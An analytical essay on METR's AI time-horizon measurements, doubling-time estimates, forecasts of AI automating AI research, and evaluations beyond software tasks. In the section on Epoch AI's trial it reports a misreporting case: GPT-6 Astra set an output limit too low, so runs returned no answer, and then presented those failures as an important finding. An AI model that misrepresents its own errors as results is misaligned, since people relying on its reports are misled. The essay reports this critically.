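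Another possible source of faster progress is AI's contribution to AI research, which METR studied at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing research probably caused most of this acceleration.

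Outsiders can't check that explanation against the alternatives. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. To test the slowdown argument properly, outsiders would need to know how much of the training compute now goes to reinforcement learning and how much each further increase improves the models.

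## The growth trend and the forecasts drawn from it

Published doubling times for the 50% time horizon range from about three to seven months, although they mostly describe the same models. The estimates differ because researchers start the trend in different years and because METR has changed its tasks.

### How METR fits a doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each model's time horizon against the model's release date. It uses only models whose time horizon was the longest so far when they came out. It then finds the straight line that passes closest to the points:

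$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{d}{T}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $d$ is the number of days since a starting date, and $a$ sets the height of the line. The right-hand side rises by one every $T$ days, and each rise of one in $\log_2 h$ doubles $h$, so $T$ is the doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days from models released between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR published new figures that include models up to Claude Opus 4.5. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR calculated them.

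| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The start date matters so much because time horizons barely grew in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A trend line that starts in 2023 averages this flat stretch with the rapid growth that followed, while one that starts in 2024 begins just before the rise and so is about as steep as it could be.

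Leaving out even a few models can change the estimated doubling time. A rough fit to the published time horizons of thirteen models, from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, gives the same doubling times as METR's fit, 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. Without the two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, the doubling time since 2023 falls to 92 days.

Changing the tasks from TH1 to TH1.1 also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 to 131 days. The two confidence intervals overlap a great deal, but METR points out that they show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1, so the change matters more than the overlap suggests.

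### Whether growth sped up in 2024

A single straight line doesn't fit the thirteen models very well. It puts GPT-4o at 18 minutes, more than three times its measured time horizon, and Opus 4.5 at 2 hours 10 minutes, less than half of what METR measured. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are above the line, most models from 2022 to late 2024 are below it, and the models from 2025 are above it again. Accelerating growth would produce this pattern. METR also noticed that a straight line fits slightly less well with TH1.1 than with TH1.

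In August 2025, growth still seemed to be speeding up gradually. ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time on METR's tasks at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On TH1.1, the speed-up looks more like a sharp bend in the middle of 2024.

Some of that bend may come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, the range that the best models crossed in 2024, so a small gain in ability could have produced most of that increase in time horizon. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days between GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, and about every 115 days between o1 and Opus 4.5, after models had passed that range.

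That is still much faster than the long-run rate, so the flat stretch can't explain the whole bend. It also doesn't explain why so little happened between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, since both models were already in the range where progress should have been easy. Some real acceleration seems likely, whether from reinforcement learning or something else, but the 89-day figure probably overstates it.

### Linear, exponential and faster growth

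Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the growth was exponential by comparing an exponential fit with two alternatives, using data from models released up to March 2025.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025, six years after GPT-2, so linear growth would have meant an increase of about ten minutes a year. At that rate, GPT-4 would have had a time horizon of about 40 minutes in March 2023, but METR measured it at 3.5 to 5.4 minutes.

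Hyperbolic growth is much faster than exponential growth. The usual formula is

$$h = \frac{c}{t^* - t}$$

where $t$ is the date, $c$ is a constant and $t^*$ is a date at which the time horizon becomes infinite. The time horizon doubles whenever the time left until $t^*$ halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling took eight months, the next would take four, then two, then one.

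According to METR, the exponential curve fitted much better than either alternative. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would start like an exponential and then level off at a maximum, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the maximum is very hard to estimate from the early part of such a curve. If time horizons were going to level off at 1,000 hours, growth at 5 hours would be only 0.5% slower than with no limit.

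Ruling out hyperbolic growth, an extreme kind of acceleration, doesn't rule out milder kinds. For example, each doubling might take 5% or 10% less time than the last. METR's comparison also stopped in March 2025, before most of the models that lie well above the long-run line.

Jonas Moss, who has reanalysed METR's data, argues that the data can't be used to distinguish between different growth paths. The table shows why this matters for forecasts by comparing three curves fitted to the thirteen models up to Opus 4.5. One curve has a constant doubling time, one speeds up smoothly, and one has a doubling time that drops from about 260 days to about 93 days in May 2024. The typical error is the factor by which a curve typically misses a model's measured time horizon.

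| Curve | Typical error | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 2.0-fold | 8 hours |
| Smooth acceleration | 1.5-fold | 54 hours |
| Sudden change in May 2024 | 1.3-fold | 112 hours |

The accelerating curves fit the past better, but they also have more adjustable parameters, and the date of the sudden change was chosen after seeing the data. For most models, METR's confidence intervals run from about half the estimate to about double it. It is therefore hard to rule out any of the three curves by the size of its errors alone, yet their forecasts for one year ahead differ by a factor of 14.

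The best-fitting curve didn't give the best forecast. METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, about a quarter of what the curve with the sudden change predicts. The smooth curve predicted twice the reported figure, and the constant one predicted less than a third of it. METR used new tasks for that measurement, so it isn't an exact test of the forecasts.

### How TH1.1 ran out of hard tasks

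METR kept using TH1.1 for the first models of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview followed in the spring with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR added it to the results page on 8 May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

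To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the collection that were estimated to take humans more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. With so few unsolved long tasks, the 50% point depends heavily on a few results and on the shape of the fitted curve. If a model passed every task, the results would show only that its time horizon was longer than the tasks could measure.

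By September METR had added no further models to the page, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 lacked published time horizons. METR doesn't promise to test every important model, so a missing result doesn't necessarily mean that a test failed. But the record of the best public models is incomplete for the middle of 2026, when it would have been most useful for testing forecasts.

METR had to judge new models in other ways. In September it examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic and concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Such evidence can show that one model is better than another, but it is hard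 to convert into hours.

Replacing the long tasks is expensive. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its baseliners, three successful attempts at a 27-hour task would cost between about $4,000 and $8,000, excluding bonuses and failed attempts. Each baseliner would also have to work on the task for several days. Cotra wrote in March that her colleagues might struggle to build tasks that could measure the best models through the end of the year.

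### What the new tasks show

METR published results from a new collection of tasks, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that it includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original collection. METR also tested models on open-ended work that calls for judgment, but the time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours.

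*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in TH2 are mostly estimates. The title overstates the result a little, since 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days. As with the older tasks, errors in the estimates would distort the doubling time only if they were worse for longer tasks. If the estimates for three-hour tasks are right but tasks listed at 27 hours take half as long, growth over the past year would be about fivefold instead of tenfold, and the doubling time would be about five months.

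The change of tasks makes it hard to join the new results to the old ones. The simplest test is to take Opus 4.5's time horizon on TH1.1, which METR originally put at 5.3 hours, and extend it by a year at each of the TH1.1 doubling times:

| Doubling time | Models it comes from | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | Since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 130.8 days | Since 2023 | 37 hours |
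| 88.6 days | Since 2024 | 93 hours |

The measured 27 hours is between the two slower forecasts. Growth from 5.3 to 27 hours in a year means doubling about every 156 days, or about every 148 days if the starting point is 4.9 hours, METR's figure for Opus 4.5 after its March correction. On this comparison, the very fast growth since 2024 did not last.

But on TH2 alone, time horizons are doubling every 110 days. If the best public model has a time horizon of 27 hours and growth has been steady at that rate, the best model a year earlier would have had one of about 2.7 hours, a little over half of what METR measured for Opus 4.5 on TH1.1.

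The mismatch is even larger for Opus 4.6. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November would mean doubling every seven to eight months, slower than the long-run trend. Much more likely, the two collections differ in how long a "12-hour" model's tasks should be. The 12-hour estimate may also have been too high, since one of METR's adjusted estimates published in March was a little over 5 hours. Going from 5 hours to 27 in nine months would mean doubling every 3.7 months, almost the same as the new trend.

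That close agreement is partly luck, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 could easily have been 4 or 8 hours. Still, the most natural reading is that growth in 2026 was fast and that TH1.1 made the best models of early 2026 look further ahead than they were. To check this properly, METR would have to compare the same models on both collections, as it did when it moved from TH1 to TH1.1.

### How the forecasts turned out

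A forecast of when AI will reach a given time horizon needs a starting point $h$, a target $H$ and a doubling time $T$:

$$\text{time needed} = T \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

If the starting point is too high by a factor of two, the forecast date is only one doubling time too early. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more for distant targets, because the formula multiplies the error by the number of doublings.

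In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI would reach a time horizon of one month, defined as 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of just under an hour, about 7.4 doublings short of one month. With a doubling time of 207 days, AI would reach one month in the spring of 2029.

From 27 hours, the target is only 2.6 doublings away:

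| Doubling time from November 2026 | One-month time horizon |
|---|---|
| 110 days (TH2) | September 2027 |
| 131 days (TH1.1 since 2023) | October 2027 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | April 2028 |

Even if growth slowed to the long-run rate, models would now reach one-month tasks before the start of METR's range. The forecast would be right only if the doubling time lengthened to about nine months or the TH2 results were much too high. It can't be proven wrong until a model reaches 167 hours, but it looks too slow. The forecasters' main mistake was probably giving too little weight to the faster growth that had already started in 2024.

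One forecast was that reinforcement learning might bring an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR's published figures first passed 8 hours about six months later, with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If the lower estimates for that model are right, reaching 8 hours took even longer.

The pace that ryan_greenblatt estimated in August 2025 was a better guide. Extending GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes at the 2025 rate of one doubling every 135 days gives about 25 hours for 20 November 2026. The historical rate of one doubling every 210 days gives about 11 hours. The August post didn't include this calculation, and the 25-hour figure may be accurate partly because the tasks changed. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1 would have given 40 hours.

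On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because recent growth might have been faster.

Seven weeks later, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of 12 hours, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by then. Going from 12 to 100 hours in ten months takes about three doublings, or one every 100 days, so she was assuming that the pace since 2024 would continue.

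With a few weeks of 2026 left, Cotra's January forecast is closer than her revised one. A time horizon of 27 hours is slightly above her January median and about a quarter of her revised guess. A model released in December could raise the time horizon, but probably not by the two doublings needed to reach the revised guess.

Cotra's revised forecast was for "the sorts of software tasks in METR's suite", meaning TH1.1, and she doubted that METR could measure it. If models do about twice as well on those tasks as on TH2, the best model's time horizon on TH1.1 might be around 50 hours. Her revised guess would still be too high, though by less than on TH2. She based much of the revision on the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which was weak evidence for so large a change because it was a single measurement with a wide interval, and the suite was running out of tasks hard enough to test the models.

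Forecasts that convert a general capability score into a time horizon seem to have overshot by more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index that put the best 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam mainly objects that such figures poorly match records of work inside AI companies, but the estimate also conflicts with METR's measurements. In November, METR found a *50%* time horizon of up to 27 hours, and for earlier models the 80% time horizon was typically a quarter to a sixth of the 50% one. That ratio would put the best 80% time horizon between 4 and 7 hours.

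The conversion probably failed because it extended a line well past the time horizons used to fit it. A model's score might keep rising steadily while the tasks get harder for AI in ways that shorter tasks didn't test. The new tasks may also be harder for their length than the old ones, in which case the conversion might be nearly right for TH1.1 but wrong for TH2.

### What could speed up or slow down the trend

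AI could speed up the trend by helping to build its successors. METR found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They found that the real speed-up was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario from their organization, AI Futures Project, in which AI rapidly takes over AI research.

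As a result, the contributors to that update moved their forecasts earlier. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave only a 50% chance of such an AI researcher before 2029.

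METR's study also surprised other forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, ryan_greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026. METR estimated a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could still be near the top of that forecast, but METR's central estimate is far above it.

The published time horizons don't show such a large acceleration. Between early 2024 and late 2025, time horizons on TH1.1 doubled every 89 days. If each gain on the capability index still multiplied time horizons by as much as before, twice as fast a rate of progress would shorten the doubling time to about 45 days. On TH2, time horizons doubled every 110 days.

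The new tasks may explain part of this difference, and models that Anthropic hasn't released may explain another part. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be consistent with capability jumping once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise rising at its old pace. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. METR's time horizon chart covers only public models, so it would show an acceleration inside a company some months late. If the acceleration is real, time horizons on a fixed set of tasks should start to double faster in 2027.

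Growth could also speed up without faster research, because tasks might stop getting much harder as they get longer. If Cotra is right that most year-long projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks, a model that can do 100-hour tasks might need little extra ability to do 1,000-hour ones. Each doubling would then be easier than the last. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before it, the time horizon would become infinite within three years. In practice, the measure would no longer be useful for comparing models, since a model that could do any bundle of tasks would have no meaningful limit.

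A shortage of computing power would slow this growth. The estimates by Whitfill and colleagues imply that if training compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, and methods kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen from about seven months to a little over nine. It would lengthen further if the shortage also slowed research into better methods, since researchers need compute for their experiments.

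Time horizons grew faster in 2026 than a seven-month doubling time predicted, but that rate may become a better guide again if companies have already used up the easy gains from increasing reinforcement learning. If the doubling time returned to seven months, models would still reach a one-month time horizon in 2028. If it lengthened to nine months, starting now, they would reach it around November 2028, near the start of the range that METR forecast in 2025.

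## Whether the trend holds outside self-contained software tasks

These forecasts are about software tasks that a program can score. Most paid work is different, and models could lag behind in it in two ways. They might have shorter time horizons there but improve just as fast. The other work would then follow the software trend with a delay of

$$\text{delay} = T \times \log_2 r$$

where $T$ is the doubling time and $r$ is how many times shorter the time horizon is. With a doubling time of four months, work on which time horizons are 50 times shorter is a little under two years behind. Alternatively, models might improve more slowly at the other work, so that the gap keeps growing. If time horizons doubled every four months in software and every twelve months elsewhere, the gap would quadruple every year.

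### Real bug fixes

In its original paper, METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. METR had no measured human times for these, so it used estimates OpenAI collected for how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. Time horizons again grew exponentially, but faster, doubling about every 70 days compared with 109 days on METR's own tasks since 2024.

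The 70-day figure is probably too short because the estimates leave out the time a newcomer needs to learn the code, which makes up a larger share of an easy fix than of a hard one. Suppose learning the code adds half an hour to every task. A five-minute fix then takes 35 minutes, and a two-hour fix takes two and a half hours. The gap between them shrinks from 4.6 doublings to 2.1. If models made that much progress in a year, the doubling time would be 80 days by the original estimates and 174 days with the extra half hour. The extra time can be large, since contractors took up to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code.

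The problems are also short. OpenAI's annotators estimated that about nine in ten would take under an hour, so any estimate of a time horizon much longer than an hour depends on a few dozen tasks.

### Messier tasks

METR also checked whether its results depended on how tidy its tasks were. It listed 16 features that make real work messy and scored each of its longer tasks by how many it had. The features include mistakes that an agent can't undo, an environment that changes while the agent works, limited resources, real-time coordination with others, and no clear statement of how the work will be judged.

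The tasks scored 3.2 points on average, and none scored more than 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Models did worse on the messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness lowered their success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted, so three extra points would lower a 50% success rate to about 26%. For the hypothetical model with a four-hour time horizon, making a task four times as long has nearly the same effect. At TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon quadruples in less than nine months.

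When METR compared messier tasks with tidier ones, success rates had risen at a similar rate on both. This suggests that, within the narrow range of messiness tested, models reach a given success rate later on messier tasks but improve at a similar pace. If each point of messiness continued to have the same effect, the success rate on a task nine points messier than METR's average would be over 70 percentage points lower, which is impossible for any model that starts below 70%. The results therefore don't show how well models would do at work as messy as writing a research paper, or how fast they would improve at it.

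### Nine other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, covers a wider range of work. METR didn't run new tests for most of it. It chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. It then fitted the usual curve, with an allowance for lucky guesses:

$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

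Here $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly, which is a quarter for a question with four options and zero for a question with none.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage for each model. One number can't determine both the time horizon $h$ and the steepness $\beta$, so METR assumed the average steepness from its own tasks. At that steepness, the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time task length doubles.

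The results depend heavily on the assumed steepness of the curve. If a model passes 80% of a set of ten-minute tasks, METR's assumption gives it a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A curve twice as steep would give 22 minutes, and one half as steep would give about four hours. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, METR had enough data to estimate the steepness and found it was much higher than assumed, so using the assumed value made growth look too fast.

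Some of the human times are also rough estimates. Kwa estimated times for the MATH benchmark by working through 28 maths problems against the clock, getting 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard puzzles, based on past practice for job interviews.

For science questions, maths contests and programming, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this group. This is good evidence that the trend isn't peculiar to METR's tasks, although in all these subjects a program can easily check an answer.

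Models were much worse at using a computer through its screen or a web browser. Their time horizons on the OSWorld and WebArena benchmarks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming or maths. The growth rate was similar, so METR put computer use about two years behind. In the OSWorld paper, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had made a sensible plan. But models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot.

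Those results are from early 2025, and agents have since become much better at using computers through a screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The test doesn't measure a time horizon, but we'd expect such rapid improvement if progress in computer use were following progress in software after a delay.

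Self-driving improved much more slowly than programming and maths. Its time horizon doubled about every 20 months, growing to about 1.5 times its length each year. The slowest rate in the programming and maths group was a doubling every six months, or growth to four times the length each year. METR used reports from Tesla owners of how far their cars went before a person had to take over, and converted the distances to driving time. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, the 50% time horizon is the average time between them multiplied by ln 2, so an average of 100 minutes gives a time horizon of 69 minutes.

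Tesla's self-driving system is a weak comparison with language models because it is a different kind of AI. Owners may also switch it on only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Still, the comparison shows that exponential trends can differ greatly in speed. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but over five years, growth of 1.5 times a year gives about an eightfold increase, while fourfold annual growth gives about a thousandfold increase.

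METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. It also warns that benchmarks are built from tasks that are cheap to run and score, which makes it easier to train models for benchmarks than for real work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are almost absent from the data.

### When length doesn't predict difficulty

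A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for models, so METR left out results where doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than about 1.28.

Questions about videos failed this test. On one benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. Calling this a 17-hour time horizon would be misleading, because a person can skip to the relevant part of a video.

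METR then tried a benchmark that records how much of each video someone has to watch to answer a question about it. It ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, though the true effect could have been zero. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps, since the questions are roughly the same length. This fits the compounding argument that extra length matters only if it gives the model more chances to fail.

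Pay was also a poor predictor of success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on low-paying and high-paying jobs. METR had expected this benchmark to resemble its own tasks and couldn't explain the result. The result is a reason not to assume that a model with a longer time horizon can do more valuable work.

### Unusual machine learning tasks

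*WeirdML* is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems. In one, a model has to write a program that finishes within two minutes and recognises which of five shapes is hidden in a cloud of points. In 2026, the benchmark's creator published *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to ten models that each set a new record.

Four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would take to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each problem, because the creator couldn't afford to time people. The time horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8).

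The absolute time horizons are probably too high. The four models' estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold. The creator had estimated times for three of the problems before looking at the models' estimates. The creator's times were a third as long as the models' for the lowest score and an eighth as long for the highest. Adjusting all the models' estimates to match the creator's lowers the time horizons by a factor of three to eight and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. It also brings the time horizons close to METR's, but the creator thinks this is probably a coincidence.

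WeirdML's growth rate is a better test. It is within the range of METR's estimates, but agrees less well for recent models. WeirdML time horizons rose from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.6 months. Time horizons on METR's TH1.1 tasks have doubled about every three months since 2024. WeirdML therefore supports fast exponential growth, but not the sharp speed-up in METR's data.

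The results also conflict with the idea that a task's difficulty for a model depends only on how long it takes a person. GPT-5 had a shorter time horizon for reaching high scores than for reaching low ones. The creator suggests that a problem needing a clever insight and one needing a lot of routine code could both take a person a day, but the routine code would be much easier for a model. Errors in the estimated times might explain some of the gap between GPT-5's time horizons, though adjusting the times to the creator's own estimates makes the gap larger.

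### When people judge the whole result

An automatic test usually checks only part of what an employer wants. In August 2025, METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* used both automatic tests and human review to assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR ran the tests the projects' developers had written, then had people review the code as if deciding whether to add it to the project.

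The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks. That is close to the 43% that METR's time-horizon curve predicts for tasks that take people about 1.3 hours, the average for this set. But none of its solutions was good enough to use without changes. Even those that passed lacked things such as adequate tests of their own, documentation or tidy code. METR estimated that they needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken for the whole task.

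With only 18 tasks, the true rate of usable solutions could have been as high as 15%, since a model with that rate would fail all 18 about one time in twenty. The model could also have saved a developer time even though it never finished a task. But a time horizon based on usable work would clearly have been shorter than the 59 minutes METR measured.

Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked workers to judge AI output in a much wider range of jobs. They took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations and collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who do those jobs. For tasks that take people three to four hours, models' output was good enough about 50% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

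These results differ from METR's in both level and speed. They show a 50% success rate on tasks of three to four hours in spring 2024, far above the time horizon of 5 or 6 minutes that METR found for GPT-4o, released that May. Mertens and colleagues required only minimally sufficient quality, and a worker reading a document can miss the kind of mistake that would make a program crash. GPT-3's news articles benefited from the same leniency.

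The improvement was much slower, however. On METR's curve with a steepness of 0.8, GPT-5 would pass a five- or six-minute task about 95% of the time if GPT-4o passed it half the time. Both models came out during the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, when success in their data rose by only 15 percentage points. They call this gradual improvement across many tasks a "rising tide". A "crashing wave" would be a sudden jump from failure to success on a narrow group of tasks, as METR's results might suggest. If the trend continues, they expect models to complete most text tasks to the minimal standard 80 to 95% of the time by 2029, and to need several more years for better work or near-perfect reliability.

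### Epoch AI's own work

The best models of late 2026 still fell short when Epoch AI tested them on its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

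Epoch AI scored AI models' work against the standards it sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They point out that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the unmet requirements may be the hardest. Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes.

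Partial success on a task can be worth little. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Even if the rest of the experiment was competent, its conclusion would have misled a reader who trusted it. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

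Hong and colleagues removed a twelfth task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. This makes the remaining set look slightly harder than the work as a whole. If the chart had counted as a full success and all tasks had equal weight, the leaders' average would have been 68%. Epoch AI now partly automates making such charts. In February, one of its researchers tried to hand over parts of the job to AI, and it failed every task.

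In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard for employees. Epoch AI measured the quality of the work rather than the length of the tasks, so the trial gives no time horizon. But it shows that a model can lead on general capability and have a time horizon of many hours on software tasks, yet be unable to take over an ordinary research job.

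### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Besides the TH2 time horizons, METR's November 2026 report includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

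METR had been using similar tasks for some time. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning. Three weeks later, METR (2026) gave the conceptual reasoning test to Claude Opus 5.5 and described the test as based on a dataset of rated arguments.

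Both of the November results are hard to express as a length of time. A score of zero shows that the models were below METR's standard, but not whether they were close to it or whether an average researcher would have met it. People also have many ideas for evaluations that their colleagues wouldn't find useful. Experts disagree about which philosophical arguments are good, so a model can lose points for disagreeing with the people who rated the arguments, even if it has a reasonable case.

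These tasks matter more for automating AI research than their small number suggests. An agent that can complete a day of programming still needs someone to decide which experiments are worth running. If models remain poor at deciding this, longer time horizons on checkable tasks will make researchers faster without replacing them.

### Whether success has to be checkable

Reinforcement learning depends on scoring many attempts, which might explain why models are better at coding than at judgment. A program can't readily check whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may not know for months. Companies can therefore train models far more on coding.

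Several results fit this explanation. Epoch AI warned that the speed-up it had found in programming and maths may not extend to work that is harder to check. In its trial, models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at designing experiments and interpreting results. WeirdML shows no sharp acceleration even though its answers are checkable. But models work without tools on WeirdML, and Epoch AI points out that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that.

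But checkability can't be the only factor. A program can score OSWorld's tasks by checking whether the agent changed the right file or setting, yet time horizons on them were far shorter than in programming. Time horizons also grew from seconds to minutes before companies used this kind of training on a large scale, and whatever produced that growth could improve judgment too.

Judgment tasks also differ from coding tests in more than how they are scored. Fable 5.1 had to infer from examples what Epoch AI considers a good graph, without a complete list of rules. The model had one attempt, whereas an employee learns such things over months of corrections from colleagues. Better memory or a chance to ask questions might help it more than additional reinforcement learning.

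The line between checkable and uncheckable work can also move. Epoch AI turned graphic design and research planning into lists of requirements, and a company could train a model on how well its work meets such lists. Hong and colleagues found this kind of scoring more laborious than most benchmarks, so training tasks would be more expensive and probably scarcer than in coding. Models could also learn to satisfy the list without doing good work. These are reasons to expect slower progress on judgment than on software, but they don't imply that progress will stop.

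## How long models run unattended in practice

Most people leave an agent alone for seconds or minutes at a time, although the best models of late 2026 have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The gap is partly because time horizons are measured by how long tasks take humans, and agents usually work several times faster. When METR tested o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on machine learning research problems, the agents submitted new solutions over ten times as fast as human experts, though not all of these improved on the reference solution. An agent may also run for a long time because it is stuck, as Claude was when it wandered through Pokémon levels for hours.

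### How long people leave Claude Code alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because many new users had joined and others had returned to work after holiday hobby projects.

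This growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. But users don't all switch models on the same day, and the published figures are seven-day averages, so a jump could be hard to see.

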